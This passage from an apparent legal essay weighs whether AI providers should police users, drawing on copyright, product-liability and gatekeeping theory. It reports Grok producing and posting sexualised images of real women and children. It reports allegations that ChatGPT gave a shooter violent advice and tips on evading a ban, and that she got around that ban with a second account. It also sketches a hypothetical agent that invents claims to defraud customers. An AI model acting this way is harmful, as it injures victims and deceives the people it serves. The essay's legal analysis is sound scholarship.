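Cox was not liable, because internet access has lawful uses and nobody had shown that Cox promoted piracy. Thomas observed that Cox had discouraged piracy with its warnings, suspensions and disconnections. A provider that offered an assistant without safeguards could not make that argument, but under Thomas's rule it would not need to, because failing to discourage infringement is not inducement.

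The music companies objected that this made section 512 pointless. The section protects providers from liability on the condition that they have a policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. (Cox had lost that protection for the period in question because an earlier court found its policy inadequate.) The companies argued that Congress would have had no reason to offer the protection if serving known infringers created no liability. Thomas replied that the section only provides a defence and does not create liability.

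#### Justice Sotomayor's opinion

Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected Thomas's rule. She argued that *Grokster* had allowed for other kinds of liability, including aiding and abetting, and that Thomas had ruled them out without meaningful explanation. Under his rule, she wrote, an internet provider could knowingly sell a connection to a customer who said his previous provider had cut him off for years of piracy.

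She would have asked whether Cox intended to help particular infringers. Intent can sometimes be inferred from knowledge, as in her example of the gun, but Cox did not know enough. A notice identified only the connection, and the infringer in a family home might be a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were smaller internet providers with thousands of users of their own.

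Under Thomas's rule, an AI provider could knowingly let its assistant help users infringe copyright, as long as it did not encourage them to. Under Sotomayor's test, it would matter that each request comes from a particular account and that users often state their purpose. Her opinion doesn't bind other courts on copyright, but she took the test from general principles of aiding and abetting, which remain relevant wherever Thomas's rule does not apply.

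#### How far the rule reaches

The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies and online marketplaces over their users' copyright infringement. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) writes that the majority seemingly rejected a broader standard that held a company liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it.

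But *Cox* is a copyright decision. Thomas was so strict because the Copyright Act doesn't mention liability for other people's infringement, and he was reluctant to extend what earlier judges had added to it. That reason does not apply to a statute that expressly punishes those who help, and *Cox* does not decide when a company has aided fraud, harassment or murder. Congress could also change the rule for copyright.

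Even within copyright, the decision leaves two risks for AI providers. First, a company that profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer can be liable without intending the infringement or even knowing about it. The appeals court found Cox not liable on this ground because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A provider that charges for each image, and can refuse to make any of them, is in a weaker position. Second, a court could decide that the provider itself made the infringing copy. *Cox* would not be a defence in that case, because it concerns responsibility for someone else's infringement.

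### A defective product needs no accomplice

In product liability, a company can be responsible for injuries that it neither intended nor knew about. An injured person who claims that a product's design was defective usually doesn't have to prove that anyone committed a crime. In many American states, she has to show that the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts in other states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

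In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a driver said that the steering column of his Corvair had injured his head in a head-on collision. General Motors argued that its cars were not intended for collisions. A federal appeals court held that collisions are a foreseeable result of driving, so the company had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries. General Motors had not aided and abetted the crash, and the car had many lawful uses, but neither fact was a defence.

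Courts have applied similar reasoning to software. The messaging app Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Three young men died when their car crashed at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let their parents sue. Section 230 did not protect the company because the parents were suing over the app's design, not over anything a user had posted.

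Under *Cox*, the absence of a safeguard, such as refusing some requests, proves almost nothing, but in a design case the claimant can point to the missing safeguard as the reasonable alternative and strengthen the point by showing that competitors have it. The provider can answer that refusals also obstruct lawful work. That is sometimes a good answer, since a blunt kitchen knife is safer than a sharp one but isn't a reasonable alternative to it. The court would have to compare the harm that a particular safeguard prevents with the usefulness it removes. Sacks accepts product liability as a discipline on AI companies, so his Excel comparison can't be meant to exclude this inquiry.

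Courts are more hesitant to hold a maker liable for a product's design when a third person deliberately misused it, because they may regard the crime rather than the design as the cause of the injury. The gunmakers' statute goes further and generally blocks design claims when the shooting was itself a crime. American judges disagree about whether software is a "product," but a 2024 European Union directive treats software, including AI, as one and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, so someone who suffered only humiliation would need another kind of claim.

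### Grok and the pen

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her. Grok is the AI assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. It usually posted an altered picture in the same public thread, showing the woman in a bikini or less. Some of the pictures showed children.

DogeDesigner, a popular account that supports Musk, complained that criticising Grok was like "blaming a pen" for what someone writes with it, because the person holding it decides what to write. Musk replied on January 3, 2026, that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. X's safety account made a similar statement, saying the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police.

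The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had produced on X between December 29 and January 8. It estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The group counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised and did not look at the requests, so its figures include an unknown number of images of invented people and of adults who had asked for pictures of themselves. The New York Times estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over a slightly shorter period. Both totals are too large to attribute to a few offenders who had got around the safeguards.

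Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On January 12, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later and soon ordered the company to stop. The European Commission began proceedings against X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act. The EU then amended its AI Act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The AI Act mainly regulates companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally, so the EU did not rely only on punishing individual users.

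DogeDesigner was right that the users made the decisions that mattered most morally. They chose the victims and asked for the pictures. Punishing them, as Musk promised to do, is fair whether or not the comparison with a pen is a good one. But the comparison also has to show that nobody else was responsible.

A man who wants to draw his neighbour naked with a pen has to be able to draw. With Grok, he needed only a photograph of her and a few typed words. The model composed the image by producing a body that was not in the photograph, matching it to her face and adjusting the light. Musk later pointed out that Grok generates images only when users request them. An illustrator who works on commission also draws only on request, but few people would call an illustrator who drew such a picture a neutral tool.

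Photoshop is a better comparison for Musk's side because it also does much of the technical work and can produce the same fake. But making a fake in Photoshop takes time and some skill, which limits how many people do it and how often, so it would be hard to make millions of them in eleven days.

**Who could have prevented it?** A pen's maker has no contact with the pen after selling it, as Sony had none with the Betamax. xAI's own computers processed every request, including the photograph and the instruction, before any picture existed. xAI also showed that it could intervene when it restricted the image tools on X to paying subscribers on January 9. On January 14, X announced that it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The block presumably frustrated some people who wanted to edit their own holiday photographs, but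 that is a minor inconvenience. In a design case, the victim's lawyers could present the January 14 measures as the reasonable alternative design, although American rules of evidence limit the use of later repairs to prove that a product was defective.

Someone who draws a picture with a pen decides whether to show it to anybody, but on X, Grok's own account posted the picture where the woman and her followers could see it. Musk's statement had to treat users *as if* they had uploaded the images because, in these threads, they hadn't. A user who made a picture privately in the Grok app and then posted it himself would be its publisher.

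The legal rules for toolmakers only partly help xAI. An image editor has many lawful uses, so it is not tailored to abuse in the way that a dedicated "nudify" app is. Whether xAI induced the abuse is more arguable. Reuters reported that Musk had responded with laughing emojis to edited pictures of famous people, including himself, in bikinis. A plaintiff might call that encouragement, though Grokster went much further by campaigning to win over Napster's users. On aiding and abetting, xAI had hardly any of the gap in knowledge that Cox had, since each request identified an account, a photograph and the edit the user wanted. As the dispute over Meta's advertising software showed, it is unsettled whether a company knows what its model receives, but by early January xAI's management knew from the news what was happening.

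All of these rules also assume that somebody else committed the wrong. If a court finds that xAI itself created and published the pictures, it won't need to ask whether the company was an accomplice. The user can still be liable.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January 2026 over altered pictures of her. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, argued that Grok was not a reasonably safe product. Product liability fits her case awkwardly because it developed to compensate people for physical injuries. But it does focus on what the company built, which the comparison with a pen leaves out.

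The comparison would work better for a developer who publishes an image model that people download and run on their own computers. After release he cannot see the requests, refuse them or publish the results, so he is in roughly Sony's position with the Betamax. He can limit what the model is able to do before he releases it, for instance by leaving nude images out of its training data, but somebody else could later train it on them.

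## What neutrality protected and what it relied on

Separate laws freed telephone companies, internet providers, websites and toolmakers from policing their customers, but people defend that freedom for much the same reasons. Those reasons still matter, and an assistant that refuses requests or a provider that reports its users can damage the interests behind them. The old arrangement also depended on a few facts about who does harm and how quickly, which people rarely mentioned because they were nearly always true.

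### Five reasons to leave users alone

The oldest reason for neutrality is equal access. A traveller turned away from the only inn in town, or a business without a telephone, had no alternative. If one AI assistant refuses a request, the user can usually try another, so a single refusal matters less. But competition doesn't help if all the large providers refuse the same things, and losing an account that the user's work depends on is much more like losing a telephone.

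Neutrality also protected privacy, because a company that must answer for its customers' conduct has to monitor it. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman and Posner (2004) argue that internet companies should bear more responsibility for attacks on computers. Even they would not make telephone companies liable for crank calls, partly because the companies would have to monitor everyone's calling patterns. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and some would stop if they thought an employee might read the conversations.

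The free-speech reason concerns *collateral censorship*, in which an intermediary suppresses lawful speech because it fears liability for what its users say. Suppose a builder can sue a website over a customer's review that accuses him of fraud. The site has to pay damages if it leaves up a false review, but loses almost nothing if it deletes a true one, even though the customer and the builder's future clients lose. A cautious site will therefore delete the review without finding out whether it is true.

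The law professor Jack Balkin made this part of a larger theory in *Old School/New School Speech Regulation* (2014). Old-school regulation punishes the speaker or publisher, while new-school regulation puts pressure on the owners of digital infrastructure, such as search engines and payment systems, and leaves them to deal with the speaker. According to *HLR Free Speech Symposium*, Tushnet's (2014) notes on his talk, Balkin regards such methods as variations on prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. The speaker may never get a hearing, because no official has accused her of anything.

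An AI provider that is liable for its users' crimes faces the same lopsided choice as the website. If a nurse asks which combinations of drugs are fatal, answering carries a small risk of disaster, while refusing costs the provider at most a subscription. But the nurse can still speak for herself after a refusal. She loses help with finding or writing something, which is usually a smaller loss than having a finished article deleted.

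Neutrality also left room for inventions nobody had foreseen. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, credits light regulation with allowing the internet to thrive. An early search engine or social network might not have survived lawsuits over everything it linked to or hosted. This is a good reason not to make providers approve uses in advance, but a weaker objection to refusing a short list of known harms, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, because few valuable inventions would come from such requests.

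Finally, neutrality kept the judgement of guilt with the courts. A court hears both sides, requires proof and allows an appeal, protections that many telephone customers did not fully get in the bookmaking era. A model decides in seconds from what the user has typed. This argument is weakest against refusing a request, because a refusal is not a punishment. A shopkeeper who won't sell a knife to a man shouting threats hasn't convicted him of anything. The argument is stronger against banning users, and strongest against reporting them to the police.

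### From responsibility to power

In a 2023 article, the law professor Eugene Volokh turned a motto from the Spider-Man comics around. The "Reverse Spider-Man Principle" is that with great responsibility comes great power. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law, or strong public opinion, makes a company responsible for what its customers do.
2. The company then needs the power to investigate customers and turn them away, and has a reason to use it.
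3. Its competitors are under the same pressure, so customers who dislike being supervised have trouble finding a company that just serves them.
4. Supervising customers becomes a habit. When the company makes mistakes, it can answer that the public wanted it to act.
5. It hires staff whose jobs depend on supervising customers, and who may look for more reasons to do it.
6. Supervision that began with one narrow kind of misuse spreads to others.

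The third step matters because companies otherwise have good commercial reasons to leave customers alone. Policing costs money, mistakes anger customers, and banning one group leads to demands that the company ban another. A company with no responsibility for its customers can answer those demands by saying that it polices nobody.

Volokh uses landlords as one of his examples. In *Castaneda v. Olsher*, a tenant of a mobile-home park was injured in a gang shootout involving another tenant, and argued that the landlord should not have rented to known gang members. California's highest court rejected this duty. It expected that the duty would lead landlords to turn away anyone who might belong to a gang, including families whose ethnicity, teenage children or clothes raised suspicion. In *Francis v. Kings Park Manor*, a federal appeals court declined to hold a landlord liable for one tenant's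 racial harassment of another, partly because it expected liability to lead to stricter leases, more screening and more evictions.

Other courts and legislatures have made landlords responsible for what their tenants do, and Volokh thinks the results confirm the warning. Some landlords have had to evict tenants for calling the emergency number too often, even when the tenants were reporting crimes against themselves.

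His other main example is the connected car. Few people would expect a car dealer to refuse a customer who might drive to a gang fight, and after the sale the dealer has no control over how the car is used. But a Tesla stays in contact with its maker. Airbnb once refused to rent to people it suspected of travelling to the far-right Unite the Right rally. If Airbnb was responsible for keeping its service from helping the rally, Volokh asks, why shouldn't Tesla have to stop its cars from driving there?

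Cheaper technology makes this pressure worse. American employers have long had to take reasonable care in hiring, but until at least the late 1960s this didn't include nationwide background checks, which were too expensive. Once the checks became cheap, employers who skipped them risked looking negligent, even though the legal standard had not changed, and people with criminal records found it harder to start again. AI can similarly make it cheap to read every customer's messages, and then a company that doesn't read them may seem careless.

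Volokh's evidence for the whole chain is social media. He argues that platforms moderated lightly while Section 230 protected them, and became much stricter after politicians and the public began to hold them responsible for misinformation in the mid-2010s. This history fits his theory but doesn't prove it, because platforms also police users for commercial reasons, as Prodigy did.

He claims only that decisions about holding companies responsible for misuse should take the loss of freedom into account. He also accepts that a company may choose to police its customers. His principle therefore supports a provider's right to sell an assistant that never refuses, but does little to show that a provider should sell one.

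### The case for gatekeepers

The opposing theory starts from cases where punishing the wrongdoer doesn't work. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly benefit from it, but might be able to prevent it. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. A swindler who needs an accountant's signature can't go ahead without it, so the law can penalise accountants who sign when they shouldn't.

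Kraakman did not think this was always a good idea. As Zittrain quotes him, he set four conditions, which amount to the following:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the people who commit it.
- Gatekeepers don't already have enough private reasons to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to.
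- The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

He also considered the harm to innocent people, since an accountant who suspects every client is less useful to honest ones. He distinguished three roles. A *whistleblower* tells the authorities, a *bouncer* turns away people who fail a simple test, and a *chaperone* watches over a client's conduct in a continuing relationship.

An AI provider meets some of these conditions better than most businesses. Its model receives each request before any harm occurs, and refusing takes very little effort. The third condition is harder to meet because a user can disguise his purpose, or download a model and run it on his own computer, where no provider can see what he does. Zittrain saw the same problem with file-sharing programs that worked without a central service. He expected regulators who had lost their gatekeepers to turn to software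 developers and ask them to write programs that they could recall or alter after release.

Lichtman and Posner, whose paper became a book chapter in 2006, applied this kind of reasoning to internet providers and malicious software. They begin with a retailer who employs a delivery driver. If the driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, the law can leave liability with him, because he and the retailer will agree on sensible precautions and wages. But if the driver has no money, the retailer can avoid paying for accidents and neither of them takes enough care, so the law has a reason to hold the retailer liable.

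Two further considerations help decide whether a third party should be liable. One is *control*, or how well the third party can detect or deter the wrong. The other is *activity level*. Even a retailer that can't make its drivers any safer may deliver less often, or charge more, if it has to pay for their accidents. Lichtman and Posner treat both as reasons to consider liability, though other drawbacks may outweigh them, as happens with crank calls.

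People who write computer viruses hide their tracks, and hardly any of them could pay for the damage, which by some estimates runs to billions of dollars. Internet providers are easier to find and can help limit the damage. A provider could notice that a home computer has suddenly started sending identical attachments to thousands of people, and then slow the connection or call the customer. It could also record the size and timing of traffic, but not its content, and release the records only to law enforcement.

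Lichtman and Posner are particularly critical of companies that deliberately avoid knowledge or control, such as taxi businesses that make each cab a separate corporation to limit what an injured passenger can collect. Sacks's defence of AI developers would satisfy them only if the developers' ignorance were unavoidable. A provider that deletes conversations to protect its users has a better excuse than one that does so to avoid learning about crimes, though outsiders may be unable to tell which motive it has.

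#### Objections to gatekeeping

One objection to liability is that providers will drop any customer who looks risky. Lichtman and Posner answer that restaurants also benefit their neighbours by drawing crowds, yet they still have to follow the health code. They add that the government can subsidise internet access if liability makes it too expensive, but a subsidy doesn't bring back a lawful message that the provider has blocked. They were also writing about computer viruses, which hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to send to strangers. A request for information about poisons is much harder to classify.

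Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, complains that Kraakman's approach focuses on the misconduct of the people gatekeepers control and pays little attention to those people's rights, such as privacy and free expression. Kraakman did consider burdens on innocent parties, but infringing a right isn't just another burden, and a company that does so isn't accountable to voters or, usually, bound by constitutional law.

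Others doubt that anyone can show the conditions hold. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) says that gatekeeper liability is justified only if adding it to the liability of individuals and companies deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. Policymakers can rarely establish that. Internet providers developed informal ways of fighting malicious software without being liable for it, which suggests that Kraakman's second condition may not have held in Lichtman and Posner's own example.

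Automation has since strengthened the case for gatekeepers. *Foundations for Platform Liability* argues that economics no longer justifies broadly shielding online platforms from liability, because they can profit from bad actors and can now use software to monitor for harm. Volokh also expects monitoring to become cheap, but this worries him. AI assistants sharpen the disagreement because the provider's constant contact with the user would let it prevent harm but also give it so much power over her.

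### When does a filter pay?

Cheap monitoring isn't necessarily worthwhile. Suppose an assistant receives ten million requests, and one in 100,000 is harmful. The provider installs a filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would catch 99 harmful requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, and real filters may do better or worse.

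There are 100 harmful requests, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 innocent ones. So a filter that sounds almost perfect is wrong about 99% of the time when it flags something. The result changes a great deal if harmful requests are more common or rarer:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests caught | Innocent requests flagged | Innocent flags per harmful request caught |
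|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,990 | About 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | About 10,000 | About 101 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 1 | About 10,000 | About 10,100 |

Let *H* be the average harm the provider prevents by catching a harmful request, and *C* the average harm it causes by flagging an innocent one. If we ignore the cost of running the filter, it does more good than harm when *H* is larger than *C* multiplied by the number in the last column.

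Suppose a flag leads only to a refusal, which costs an innocent user $5 worth of time and annoyance. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the filter is worth using when *H* is above about $505. That includes frauds that would each take $5,000 from a victim, but not petty scams that would take $50. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the filter would be worth using even against the petty scams. At one in ten million, *H* would have to exceed about $50,000, so the filter would not be worth using against most frauds, but it still would be against requests for help with a weapon that could kill many people.

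*H* includes only harm that the refusal prevents, which reflects Kraakman's third condition. If nine out of ten refused users get the same help elsewhere, *H* falls to a tenth, and the $5,000 fraud no longer justifies the filter in the middle row.

*C* depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. If employees check every flagged conversation, they will read about 10,000 innocent conversations to find 99 harmful ones. If the provider calls the police instead, a mistake might cost $2,000, and *H* would have to be above $200,000. Mistakes would also tend to fall on the same people, such as nurses, crime novelists and security researchers, much as the California court expected certain families to have trouble finding a home.

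On these numbers, policing is most justified for harms that are grave or very common, and a refusal needs much less justification than a report to the police. Policing everything that might be illegal would do more harm than good. Refusing some requests would still be worthwhile, unless nearly everyone refused could get the same help elsewhere.

### What the old arrangement relied on

Leaving misuse to the law requires an identifiable human wrongdoer. The bookmaker cases had one, but Weil's example of an AI agent that commits fraud without being asked may not.

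Enforcers also have to be able to reach the wrongdoer. Lichtman and Posner's virus writers are in principle identifiable people, but a victim in Ohio can't do much about an anonymous virus writer on another continent. A small chance of prison may not deter that virus writer either.

Third, neutrality relied on misuse taking effort. Robocalls took less effort because a machine did the dialling, and computer networks had already made copyright infringement easier. Zittrain explains that before networks, anyone who wanted to infringe on a large scale needed copying equipment and a way to distribute the copies, and therefore a business to pay for them. Networks let ordinary people produce the same result through many small favours to friends and strangers. Congress responded with the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, which allowed prosecutors to charge people who copied without seeking a profit,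 but enforcement didn't get enough money or priority to bring infringement back down to its earlier level.

These conditions can fail separately. A man who uses a chatbot to write one threatening letter to his neighbour is easy to find and has done limited harm, so the traditional answer works about as well as it did for the telephone. It works badly against an anonymous gang running 50,000 tailored romance frauds at once, because the police can't reach the gang and the effort of writing to each victim no longer limits how many frauds it can run.

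### When every request is lawful

Sometimes there is no wrongdoer. Suppose a town asks for comments on a plan for new housing, and 40,000 people each have an assistant write a detailed objection. Every objection is lawful and many are sincere, but the planning office has to read them and stops functioning for months. A defender of neutrality can't leave this problem to the law, because nobody has broken the law.

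Filtering individual requests doesn't work either, since none of the 40,000 is harmful by itself. The provider could limit the number of letters, but it would then be deciding how much lawful political speech a town should receive, and Balkin and Volokh would both have good reason to object.

Lichtman and Posner discuss a similar problem with software updates. Each computer owner decides whether an update is worth the trouble to her, and many skip it. This lets viruses spread, so everyone may end up worse off than if everyone had updated. Each careless owner contributes too little to the harm to be worth suing. Lichtman and Posner suggest that a company in Microsoft's position could coordinate its customers, for instance by blocking internet access for computers with outdated software.

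Their idea of activity level also fits the planning letters, because charging providers for the burden they create would raise the price of mass letter-writing without anyone judging a particular letter. But they are wary of relying on activity level alone. A company that pays for the harm its customers do to others, but gets no credit for the good they do, will serve too few customers. The letters that never get written might include one that points out a flood risk. The town would probably do better to change its own procedure, for example by grouping identical arguments or confirming that each writer lives there. The assistant could then stay neutral, but somebody would have to notice the problem and make the rule before the damage is done.

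### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured. Her use of ChatGPT tests both theories because OpenAI had been monitoring users and had noticed her before the attack.

OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the account of the suspect in a Canadian shooting in 2025, and the company removed it in June, before the attack, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). She had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do and some urged managers to tell the police, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Open AI sperrte Konto der Kanada-Verdächtigen acht Monate vor Amoklauf*.

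OpenAI did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) until after the shooting. It said later that a referral required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", which the account did not seem to show, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). OpenAI also said that too many referrals would intrude on privacy and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing, which are reasons Volokh might have given.

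The ban itself had not worked. The shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the RCMP published her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, the company promised several changes:

- better detection of people who try to get around its safeguards, with priority for the highest-risk offenders;
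- stronger procedures for contacting the police when a conversation shows an "imminent and credible risk";
- a direct point of contact for Canadian law enforcement.

The second promise uses the same wording as the earlier test, so we can't tell from it alone whether OpenAI would now report an account like hers.

In Kraakman's terms, OpenAI acted as a bouncer and decided against being a whistleblower. The case meets his first condition, since no penalty deters someone who intends to die. It also shows why the third matters, because she returned under another account. Other companies had only some of the information. CityNews reports that Roblox, a gaming platform, had also banned her, over a game that simulated a shooting spree, and that posts attributed to her had appeared on a gore website.

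Volokh's account fits what happened after the shooting, when public pressure made OpenAI responsible in practice and the company promised more detection and a closer connection to the police. But OpenAI had the power, software and staff to supervise users before any court had held it liable for their violence, so the account fits the period before the shooting less well, unless public expectations were already enough to count as responsibility.

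Whether OpenAI should have reported her depends partly on how many other accounts looked like hers, which only OpenAI can know. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there were 1,000 such accounts, that one of the users was going to kill eight people, and that a police visit had a one in four chance of stopping her. If we value each life at $10 million, reporting all 1,000 is worth it as long as a needless visit costs less than about $20,000, which it almost certainly does. With 100,000 such accounts, the limit falls to about $200, and reporting them all becomes hard to defend.

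Later reports raised the more basic problem of what ChatGPT itself had written. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones published Mark Follman's investigation into the shooter's conversations. ChatGPT allegedly described in vivid terms how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). It also reportedly gave her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), a version that the Canadian magazine The Tyee published in November, quotes the chatbot's advice: "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it."

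Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, reports a further allegation that ChatGPT explained how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories. Several lawsuits against OpenAI are under way, and no court has yet tested these claims. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, reports that Follman was still trying to get answers from the company in late September.

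If the allegations are accurate, the most important failure was in the chaperone's role. The model could have avoided it by declining to help, without an employee reading anything or the police visiting anyone. Volokh's worries about staff, files and informers are good reasons to be cautious about reporting users, but much weaker reasons for a model not to refuse within the conversation. A purely loyal assistant would have helped her plan and keep her account.

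## Whether an agent that plans and acts still fits

Whatever help ChatGPT gave the Tumbler Ridge shooter, she decided for herself to attack a school. Someone who uses an AI agent can leave many decisions to it, including the harmful ones. That strains the case for leaving users alone, which relied on five features of the older services:

- The service is passive and adds nothing of its own to the wrong.
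- The provider doesn't know what customers are saying or doing.
- The customer makes every harmful choice.
- The service has many lawful uses.
- The provider has no practical way to prevent a particular misuse.

### One worthless remedy, five services

Walter sells coloured sugar water at $60 a bottle as a treatment for arthritis. He knows it does nothing, so he is committing fraud whichever service he uses to sell it.

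Someone who deceives people by telephone picks the numbers and tells the lies himself. The telephone company carries his voice without knowing what he says. It could disconnect him, but it couldn't stop a particular lie without listening to the call.

If he writes a web page and rents space for it from a hosting company, the company still adds nothing to the fraud. But the company stores the page on its own machines, and its staff can read it after a complaint and take it down. So the host knows more than the telephone company and has more control.

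A word processor has all five features, at least if Walter runs a copy on his own computer. The program may correct his spelling, but its maker never sees his leaflet and can't recall it.

Suppose Walter asks an ad-writing tool for a short advertisement for a joint tonic, aimed at older customers. The tool writes that the tonic is clinically proven to ease stiff joints in 14 days, though he mentioned neither a clinical trial nor 14 days. He still reads the ad and decides to publish it, so the harmful choices are partly his. Meta's advertising software did much the same when it added "our proven system" to the Reuters journalist's ad.

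Finally, Walter gives an AI agent a photograph of the bottle, a budget, and access to his email and online shop, and types "sell this". A purely loyal agent might find that people in severe pain pay the most, invent a clinical trial, and buy ads aimed at people over 70. When a customer asks whether she can stop taking her prescription drugs, it might say yes. It might also work out that most people give up on a refund if nobody answers for three weeks. Walter ordered none of this and may never hear about it, but every step makes money for him. Pure loyalty gives the agent no reason to avoid any of these steps, which is enough for the comparison, though experiments can show how often real agents behave this way.

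| Feature | Telephone line | Web host | Word processor | Ad-writing tool | Agent told to "sell this" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing to the fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it writes the false claim | No, it plans and runs the sale |
| Provider doesn't know the content | Yes | Until somebody complains | Yes | Arguable | Arguable, though its system receives far more |
| Seller makes every harmful choice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
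| Many lawful uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provider can't prevent the misuse | Mostly | No, it can remove the page | Yes | No, the tool can refuse | No, the agent can refuse at any step |

The entries on knowledge are "arguable" because courts haven't settled whether a company knows what its model receives.

All five services have many lawful uses, so lawful uses can't explain why anyone would treat the agent differently. They also don't always protect a company. In December 2026 a federal judge in New York largely refused to drop the data-scraping company Oxylabs from a lawsuit by Reddit. The judge saw no reason to excuse Oxylabs simply because it also offers its service for legitimate purposes, according to Koenig (2026, *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*).

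The law has never required all five features. Websites keep their immunity for posts they know about and could delete, and Cox won although it had received 163,148 notices. But in all four legal models, the customer or another outsider made the harmful choice. The Kentucky judges spared Western Union because other people took the bets, and a website loses its immunity when it contributes what makes a post unlawful. An agent differs from these older services because it can make the harmful choice itself.

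A provider can partly restore the missing feature by having the agent show Walter each ad and each customer list before it acts. Walter would then have chosen the invented trial, or at least allowed it. But he would have to do some of the work he bought the agent to avoid, and the model would still have written the false words.

The agent causes even more trouble if Walter is honest. Suppose he believes in the tonic because his grandmother swore by it. If he sold it by telephone, he would make mistaken claims, but he wouldn't invent a clinical trial. The agent might, and customers would then receive what looks like a deliberate lie, though no human told it. As in Weil's example of the agent that commits fraud unasked, a policy of leaving misuse to the criminal law would leave nobody to deal with this.

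### Software as an instrument

Defenders of neutrality can reply that an agent is only a complicated tool, and that whoever uses it is responsible for what it does. American contract law already treats software agents this way. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to a message without a person reviewing it. Under the act, two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. The drafters wrote in their commentary that the program is a tool of the person who employs it, who is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own.

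The rule prevents a business from escaping a bad bargain by blaming its computer. Air Canada tried a similar argument in 2024, after its website's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

This answer works well for most civil claims against Walter. He has to honour the sales the agent made, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against his false advertisements without proving he meant to deceive anyone. It works poorly for crimes that require a guilty mind, because the rule attributes the agent's bargains to him but not an intention he never had. It also doesn't cover the company that made the agent. The act determines which customer is bound by a contract, and it doesn't free toolmakers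 from responsibility for defective tools.

The drafters had in mind programs that act only within preset instructions. They expected that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and that courts could then read the definition in light of that change.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A lawsuit over online shopping has brought the claim that an agent simply is its user before an appeals court. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of entering customers' accounts covertly and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports.

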